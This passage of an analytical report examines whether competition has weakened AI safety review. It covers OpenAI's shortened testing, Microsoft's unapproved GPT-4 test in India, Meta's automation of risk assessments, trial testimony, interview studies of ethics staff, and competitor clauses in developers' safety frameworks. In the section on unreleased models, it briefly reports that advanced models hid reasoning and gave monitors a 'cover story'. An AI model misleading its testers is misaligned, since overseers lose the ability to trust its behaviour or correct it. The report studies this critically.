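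The sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The person testing o3 gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company with no rivals would also like to serve eager customers sooner, but it could make them wait without losing them to a competitor, so competition probably makes demand harder to resist. The newspaper's report can't show how much of the hurry came from competition and how much from demand.

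### Microsoft's rush to put a chatbot in Bing

Microsoft's rush began before ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, when chief executive Satya Nadella decided that generative AI was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to a New York Times investigation that Communications Today reprinted. Ethicists and other employees had already warned in writing that a planned Microsoft chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023.

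A month later Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, sent colleagues an email that the Times saw. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product would be the long-term winner, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

Schillace's email is an unusually plain statement of first-mover advantage, and since he was writing to colleagues, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate for the public. But he sent it after the Bing launch, so it can't explain how Microsoft reviewed Bing, and the Times didn't report that any reviewer acted on it. His advice also depends on which faults someone thinks are fixable. Microsoft can correct a wrong answer about opening hours the next day, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already used to hurt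 people.

Microsoft was also breaking up one of its largest ethics teams, the Ethics and Society group, which trained and advised product leaders. In October 2022 the company moved most of the group's members to other teams. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. After the launch they recorded concerns that people might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes or think it was human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March.

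Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. Five current and former employees said Microsoft didn't consistently enforce or follow the policies her office wrote. Three people said the ethics experts working on the chatbot couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton said key people had access to the data. Both statements could be true if the ethics experts weren't among them.

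Microsoft had already dispersed most of its ethics team when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is hard to attribute the cuts to that release. Google hurried because a rival had overtaken it, whereas Microsoft seems to have hurried because it had early access to OpenAI's technology and saw a chance to get ahead. Both motives are competitive, so a company may cut back on review when it expects to win as well as when it fears losing.

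Microsoft publicly defended launching Bing Chat early by arguing that it couldn't learn enough in private. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot unfinished, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

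### The test in India

The most serious allegation against Microsoft is that it skipped a review altogether. Microsoft and OpenAI share a Deployment Safety Board, which reviews the most capable models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's processes date from 2021 and covered models including GPT-4.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. In the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had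 used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Microsoft's denial did the accusers a lot of damage at the time. Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees warned of recklessness at AI companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presents the India test as his only specific complaint in the Times article, then adds that Microsoft denied it.

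Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who did more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the board. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it.

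According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed using GPT-4 but did not confirm that it lacked approval to do so. The confirmation still contradicts the basis of Shaw's denial, which was that the tests involved no OpenAI model. Together with the New Yorker's interviews and documents, it makes this the best-supported case of a developer bypassing a review that its own rules required. It is also one of the weakest cases for blaming competition, because the test took place in 2022, before ChatGPT's release or within a month of it, and none of these accounts explains why Microsoft didn't wait for the board. Microsoft did not disclose the trial at first, which Semafor criticised in 2023 as a breach of the company's own transparency principle.

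Microsoft has enforced the rule at other times. In 2024 it withdrew WizardLM-2, a model that researchers in Beijing had published without the required safety check, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Taking a model down is a poor substitute for reviewing it first, because people may already have copied it.

Microsoft handled two outside models very differently in 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up testing of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so that Microsoft could offer it to cloud customers unusually quickly. A few months later, testers reported "ugly" safety findings about xAI's Grok 4, and Microsoft limited it to a private preview for selected customers. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) presented this as a more cautious approach. The contrast suggests that how much Microsoft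 hurries its reviews depends on the product and the test results, and hasn't simply increased each year.

### Meta's approvals

Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, but it drew little attention. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject if a user asked about religion. In November 2022 Meta withdrew another AI tool, Galactica, after three days of criticism over its inaccurate and sometimes biased summaries of research.

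Before a launch, Meta employees had to answer questions about the risks, including how people might misinterpret their work. Some projects were also reviewed by public relations staff and by compliance experts, who checked them against the company's privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. After ChatGPT appeared, employees circulated memos urging Meta to speed up its approval process. The Washington Post reported this in January 2023, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always considered efficiency but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

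This is weak evidence that review has eroded, because only one employee described the memos and the Post didn't report whether Meta acted on them. But the memos do show that staff as well as executives can press for speed. Google's employees had likewise complained that their company never released its best work.

Meta made a much larger change in 2025. That May, NPR, the American public broadcaster, obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. People had previously done almost all of them. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements.

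Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated problems. According to the documents, people would review projects that raised new risks or whose teams asked for it, but human review would no longer be the default. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in some sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's stated test is whether a problem is new or complicated, so a sensitive subject doesn't by itself guarantee human review.

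The 90% figure is less drastic than it sounds if most small changes to an app need only a questionnaire. The weak point is the sorting, because a team that doesn't recognise a new kind of risk in its own product may answer the questions in a way that keeps the product away from the people who would have noticed. These reviews covered privacy and social harm in app features, so the change is weak evidence of how Meta tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities.

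### What witnesses said under oath

In spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI, which he had helped to found, had abandoned its charitable mission. Several witnesses testified about safety review. They could be prosecuted for lying, so their testimony carries more weight than an anonymous remark to a reporter.

Murati testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). SarkariForms' repost of a Business Insider article, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, reports that McCauley gave a matching account about GPT-4 Turbo.

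The two women's reported evidence was about a false statement. If Altman made it, he may have tried to avoid a review, but that doesn't establish whether the board reviewed the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He put it in a question to David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit organisations. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer answered on the assumption that Molo would prove it. Schizer said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

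The trial coverage also makes it easy to confuse two episodes, because The Next Web and the Business Insider article both placed the GPT-4 Turbo launch in India, where Microsoft tested GPT-4 in 2022. These were different models, and the accusation against Altman isn't evidence about what Microsoft did. Molo also raised Microsoft's test with Schizer, but again only as a question, and Schizer had no direct knowledge of the test.

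Most of the witnesses had some reason to favour one side. McCauley had voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati also told the court she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes her evidence harder to dismiss. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. If she is right, OpenAI's directors had no chance to question the launch that later made its rivals hurry.

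Rosie Campbell worked on long-term safety at OpenAI until 2024. She testified that the company had become more focused on products and had closed both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her team left rather than take another job there. Closing the teams left fewer specialists to consult, but it didn't necessarily weaken the tests on the next release, because the teams studied the dangers of future AI. Under questioning, she said that Musk's xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

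Helen Toner, who also voted to remove Altman, had made a broader accusation in a 2024 interview (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. OpenAI responded that an independent review had found the board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", or on the pace of development (Fortune, 2024). Both statements can be true, because directors can dismiss a chief executive whose account of safety checks they don't trust without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

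The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It was deciding Musk's legal claims about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict doesn't mean it disbelieved Murati or McCauley. The reports of their evidence don't mention the week of GPT-4o tests or the shorter testing times of 2025, and accounts of both still rest on what people told journalists.

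### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

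Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but the companies hadn't yet made that decision. The models were still unreleased because the companies had struggled to make them safe enough, so in that respect review was delaying their release.

The article describes another way review can weaken. Researchers said the most advanced models showed less of their reasoning than earlier ones, and sometimes produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model can mislead its testers, a week of testing will find less than it used to, even if the company hasn't changed its rules. A developer would have to lengthen or improve its tests to keep its review as effective as before.

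OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the reply Axios printed, OpenAI didn't say how long it now tests a model, so its current testing time can't be compared with the six months for GPT-4 or the few days in 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies delayed some work in 2026.

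### What press reports can show

Journalists have been good at finding out what happened and the reasons people gave for it. They saw Schillace's email and Meta's plans for automation, and nobody would have learned of either from a published safety policy. Companies have also confirmed important parts of the stories. An OpenAI representative agreed that the GPT-4o tests took a week, and Microsoft admitted using GPT-4 in India after first denying it in 2024.

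But, as at Google, the people who come forward are mostly the unhappy ones, and reviews that go well rarely make the news. Press reports can therefore show that a hurried review took place, but not how common such reviews are. If one company rushes five of its 100 reviews and another rushes 50, but reporters hear about three at each, the two will look equally careless.

Reports can also understate the problem, because some of the people who know most can't talk. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares in the company. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would drop those terms and release former employees from them. Before that, others with similar stories may well have kept quiet.

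Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. Many outlets repeated the Financial Times story within days, and some added the earlier GPT-4o report as though it were part of a longer list, but the 2025 claims come from the same eight people. The evidence for the India case is stronger because Kokotajlo's account, the New Yorker's investigation and Microsoft's confirmation don't all depend on one article.

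The biggest gap in these reports is what a longer review would have found. The Post didn't identify a fault in GPT-4o that a second week of testing would have caught, and NPR couldn't yet know what Meta's software missed that its human reviewers would have noticed. The closest evidence came from a tester who described dangerous capabilities appearing two months into the work on GPT-4. To answer the question properly, a company would have to keep testing a model after a rushed release for as long as it used to test models before release, and publish any problems it found in that time.

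## What interview and document studies find inside companies

Academic researchers have asked ethics staff about their ordinary work as well as launches that went wrong, usually after promising not to name the staff or their employers.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) is based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They included software engineers, product managers and researchers. The interviews covered both whether ethics staff managed to set up new procedures and whether those procedures changed any products.

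One basic obstacle was that ethics staff didn't always know when a product was due for release, so they couldn't plan their work around the date or ask for more time. Investment in ethics was also uneven. Interviewees described a habit of "release and review", in which companies released a product first and reviewed it afterwards. A company that does this doesn't need a fast-track review, and it leaves no memo about one for a reporter to find.

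The staff had little formal power, and made the most progress when they presented ethics as a matter of product quality or preparation for regulation. That compromise makes it hard to raise harms that break no rule and don't make the product worse for its buyers.

### Interviews from before the race

Ethics staff had similar complaints before ChatGPT. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, the 2020 paper was among the first of many to report that the drive for profit and speed left this work short of resources. Interviewees in a 2019 study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd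 said their companies had told them to respond to, and ideally avoid, "public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and about 40 hours spent at industry talks and events in 2022. The paper came out in June 2023, so much of what the interviewees described probably happened before ChatGPT was released.

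Product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work. One former employee of a large company said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model. Advice could change a project's direction at the design stage, but just before launch it meant rushed work or a delay.

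Employees got little reward for raising problems. Companies judged them by measures such as revenue or monthly users, so a reviewer who wanted to slow a product down had to argue in those terms. One intern's job was to show that his company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Another man, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected that he would have to become a whistleblower if something went wrong close to a launch, and he saw no protection for himself.

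Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The intern had three bosses in three months. Reviewers without formal authority rely on personal contacts, and a reorganisation can cut those off even if nobody loses a job. Google's repeated moves of its responsibility staff may therefore have harmed their work in ways that its headcount and number of reviews don't reflect.

One of Ali's interviewees also recalled that engineers would ask whether they had to reach 80% or 85% on a fairness test, and there was often no clear answer. This is a reason for caution about the similar scores that Jen Gennai mentioned at Google in December 2022, because some companies apparently had no pass mark to lower.

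Many products may never have reached a reviewer. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team there. The sample is tiny and made up of acquaintances, but the result fits the Google employees' description of ethics review as almost entirely voluntary.

The main sample has its own bias. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated or brave. Because the paper doesn't name the companies, outsiders can't match the accounts to particular launches.

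### What has changed since

Later interviews contain many of the same complaints, but also some evidence of stronger review. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI. Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the authors, who are at Microsoft.

Responsible AI wasn't part of the job description for 14 of the 22 people, who volunteered for it or raised concerns as they came up. One said leaders claimed to love the work but didn't include it in the company's formal goals, and people got little recognition for doing it. Colleagues often saw the advocates as obstacles, so some avoided the term "responsible AI" and talked about good design instead.

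But another interviewee described a review committee that could block a release: "you've got to meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship". With a rule like that, reviewers don't have to persuade each team anew. Some advocates even used competition to argue for review, telling product teams that customers cared about safety and that a responsible product would stand out from its rivals.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. In more than 120 of them, participants or researchers mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. From 2023 onward, however, researchers reported more jobs dedicated to responsible AI, more formal procedures and more internal audits. Individual enthusiasts had often improvised fairness testing, but some teams began to do it routinely and earlier in a project.

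Participants in two studies, from 2024 and 2025, said unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. Startups were even less able to do such work than large companies, partly because they were struggling to survive. This is consistent with competitive pressure weakening review, but startups also have less money and fewer specialists, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

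The figure of 120 studies counts papers that mention the problem, and several of them may draw on people at the same few firms, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect review. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, though they gave plenty of space to criticism of the industry.

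Researchers most often examined fairness testing, documentation, and ways to make models' decisions understandable. Their studies therefore provide more evidence about ethics review than about how a developer checks whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that AI professionals in various roles and industries described workplaces where speed, scale and measurable performance mattered more than sustained ethical reflection. It attributes this more to deadlines, funding expectations and performance targets than to personal indifference. A company could face all of these pressures even without a close rival.

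### Frimpong's theory of ethics suppression

Most of these researchers treated competition as background. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) is mainly about competition and compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

Frimpong defines ethics suppression as a situation in which a company's formal ethical oversight has little practical effect on its decisions. This happens when reviewers come to have less authority or less ability to take a concern to someone more senior, or when timing or priorities shift against them. It can happen even if nobody is hostile to ethics or orders the reviewers to keep quiet.

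Suppression differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible. A company would be ethics washing if it set up a review panel to impress regulators and never intended to follow its advice. If a company set up a panel in good faith but then scheduled launches too early for the panel to read the test results, Frimpong would call it suppression, because the commitment was sincere but the panel lost its influence.

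Frimpong proposes five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can advise, but can't challenge or change a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for discussion and safety checks, so review becomes a formality.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** commercial incentives put speed and technical leadership ahead of ethical concerns.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineers, lawyers, policy staff and others share responsibility, and it becomes unclear who must act.
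- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company publicises its ethics work while the people doing it have little influence inside.

The first four could explain how reviewers lose influence. The fifth comes closer to restating the definition, since the theory is supposed to explain visible oversight with little power.

To apply the theory, Frimpong collected public documents, including company policies, executives' statements, news reports and academic papers. After reading them several times, Frimpong sorted the evidence by hand, without a numerical score, under five headings: the ethics structures each company had, their power over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, employees' ability to raise or act on concerns, and the outcome. The possible outcomes were that ethical influence was preserved, constrained, bypassed or weakened.

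Frimpong concluded that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited authority, and that competition increased the tension between review and release. None of the companies openly rejected ethics. Frimpong took Microsoft's relatively mature system as evidence that good formal structures don't remove the risk.

Frimpong's choice of companies makes it impossible to show that competition was the cause. To be included, a company had to face strong competitive pressure and already have a documented controversy or internal dispute over AI. Because every company in the sample had both, the study can't show whether competition makes such problems more likely. Frimpong would have needed some companies that faced strong competition without these problems, or had them without much competition.

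The dates of the sources are also a problem. The evidence of conflict at Google centres on the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and its sources date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Frimpong's source for the reported cuts to Google's responsible innovation teams is a 2019 news story about a different event, the company's decision to scrap an external ethics board. In the Meta case, one of the two sources cited for concerns about AI-generated misinformation and openly released models is a 2018 book on content moderation.

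Frimpong found that evidence of conflict was "less visible" at Microsoft, which should have made the company the most useful test of the theory. But Frimpong took the case as a sign that even well-governed companies are exposed to pressure. If both visible conflict and its absence support the theory, no company could count against it. Reporting on Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India was already available and offered better evidence, but the paper doesn't use it.

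Frimpong also presents shorter review times as a key finding but gives no review times for any of the four companies. The reported drop in review time at OpenAI, from six months to a few days, would have been relevant.

Frimpong concedes that one person did all the coding and that another might have emphasised different events. Frimpong also acknowledges that, without interviews or internal records, the study can describe patterns visible from outside but not what executives intended. The method is meant for exploring how organisations work rather than establishing specific causes, according to Frimpong, who recommends interviews as a next step. Some of the conclusions are firmer than these limits justify, such as the claim that competition "shortened governance periods".

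The concept still helps in deciding what to look for. Frimpong suggests that regulators ask whether reviewers can veto a release, whom they report to and how independent they are. Regulators would learn more from the answers than from counting committees or published principles. Bard is a plausible example of the problem, because its reviewers had no say over whether to launch, according to Gennai.

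However, "suppression" implies that the reviewers once had influence and lost it. Showing this requires evidence from both before and after the supposed loss, and the older interviews suggest that many ethics staff never had much power.

### How much of the weakness is new

Interviews reveal everyday habits that press reports mostly miss, such as teams asking for advice too late or managers giving no credit for finding a problem. Ethics staff were describing these habits years before Google's 2023 race with OpenAI, so some of the weakness that people blame on the race was probably there before it began.

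The older habits may themselves have come partly from competition, because technology companies had rivals before ChatGPT. Ali's interviewees said leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds in a policy brief that companies release products quickly partly to outpace competitors, often despite ethical concerns. The brief draws on the same 25 interviews, so it isn't independent evidence.

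New competitive pressure can also do more damage where review is already weak. For example, the same rival product could harm a voluntary review at one company much more than a mandatory review at another.

The best comparison over time comes from a study by Vaast, which Deng and colleagues summarise. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, after the AI race had begun. They thought that people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This doesn't fit a simple story of decline, but people can take ethics more seriously without giving reviewers more power, and Deng and colleagues warn that greater awareness often doesn't change daily priorities. A more direct test of competition's effect would be to ask the same reviewers, before and after a rival's launch, whether they could delay a release and how often they had done so.

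## Safety policies that allow weaker safeguards if rivals release first

Several developers have stated in their own safety frameworks that a rival's conduct may affect the safeguards they use. These statements are unusually direct evidence, since a company has little reason to admit this publicly unless it wants the freedom to act on it. Insiders, by contrast, often disagree about why their company hurried a review.

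Most of these terms relax what a company must do once its tests show that a model is dangerous, rather than shortening the tests. In effect, they lower the standard for release.

Anthropic wrote the earliest safety policy of this kind in September 2023. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such term. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had safety frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced these changes in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

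### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. ("Critical" is the level above "High", for dangers with no precedent.) OpenAI could then adjust its own safeguards, on these conditions:

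- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI added the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Together, the conditions were stricter than those in the other five companies' policies at the time. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and it didn't say what would count as a meaningful increase in risk.

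The same framework has a less noticeable term that carries none of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' dangerous models and the public evidence of their safeguards. A rival's release could therefore affect an ordinary decision without any announcement. OpenAI didn't specify how much weight the group should give this factor.

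Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said the risks of persuasion didn't fit its new criteria for severe harm, and that it would handle them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Dropping the tests weakened the framework immediately by narrowing review, whereas the competitor clause has no effect until OpenAI uses it. But OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping the tests had nothing to do with rivals, so there is less evidence that competition led to this change than that it led to the competitor clause.

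The competitor clause may matter less where the law applies. In May 2026, OpenAI added a document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no such clause. Under this framework, OpenAI won't release a covered model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework also restores manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

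### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic widened its emergency clause in October 2024. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

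This was still an exception to a strict rule. Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put those measures in place in time, it would have to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by Williams and Freund for GovAI, points out that the exception made this promise conditional all along. But the exception was in a footnote, many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

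On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not weaken its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a government's hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

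The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors at that level have strong safety measures.** It will delay until it matches them.

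Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. People who worry about competition fear this situation most, and it may well be the most likely. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy, so the clarification gives outsiders little to hold Anthropic to. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

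According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals' were weaker. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could produce the same safeguards in a close race, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to retreat publicly from its own requirement. It can now go ahead without breaking any requirement, provided that it explains itself in a Risk Report, a public assessment issued every three to six months. If its case depends partly on marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe how the comparison affected the decision, and list what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

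Anthropic's main justification was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also gave three other reasons:

- It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
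- US politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- One company might find some of the later safeguards impossible to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Competition explains only part of the change. A developer with no rivals would find the thresholds just as ambiguous and the highest security standard just as hard to meet. But it could wait until it had solved those problems, while Anthropic believed that waiting would put it behind. Anthropic didn't attribute the change to any particular rival's release. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but it expected competitive pressure to get worse and was preparing for that.

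According to Williams and Freund, the change didn't weaken any safeguard Anthropic already had. It weakened promises about future models, including one to make a detailed case that the company had reduced the risks of a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

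Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies are partly responsible for the race. He said they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Williams and Freund made a similar but milder point, writing that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

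### Terms at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind moved towards a competitor clause in its policy, then partly reversed the change. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a term that lets it lower security for a model whose abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This term is easier to defend because it concerns theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one already available. The comparison by Williams and colleagues ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover Google's 2026 framework.

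Meta went further and built the comparison into its definition of "critical" risk. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches that threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon. Under a literal reading of the definition, neither model crosses the threshold, because the novice could use the other one. Meta wouldn't have to check the rival's safeguards, stay ahead of them or tell the public. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so it may be stricter in practice than it looks.

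Microsoft considers how much ability a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives an attacker material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include other companies' models. Neither company wrote that it would lower its safeguards in response to a rival. But a rival's release could make their own models look less dangerous by adding to what is already available.

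### How the baseline can fall

All these terms rely on marginal risk, so the result depends on what a company compares its model with. That could be what people can do without AI, the models of some past year, the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one.

A baseline tied to a past year doesn't change when a rival releases a new model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. In its July 2026 threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, it moves every time someone releases a riskier one.

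Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards that let through two of every 100 dangerous requests, and each considers one more per 100 a negligible increase.

1. B releases a model that lets through three.
2. A judges its next model against B's, and releases one that lets through four.
3. B judges its next model against A's, and releases one that lets through five.

After ten such releases, the newest model lets through 12 dangerous requests in every 100. That is six times as many as at the start, although no release added more than one.

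Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer prompts several others to cut their safeguards at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep."

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop the chain in this example. A would have to let through fewer than three requests, so B couldn't point to A as the weaker company. Safeguards could weaken towards the level of the least careful developer, but not below it.

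But that protection depends on accurate measurement. If A wrongly believes that B lets through six requests, A may relax its safeguards to let through five and think it is still stricter than B. B actually lets through three, so it could then use A's model to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

Such mistakes are likely because companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Companies also struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, and a company that would benefit from relaxing its own safeguards has a motive to underrate its rival's.

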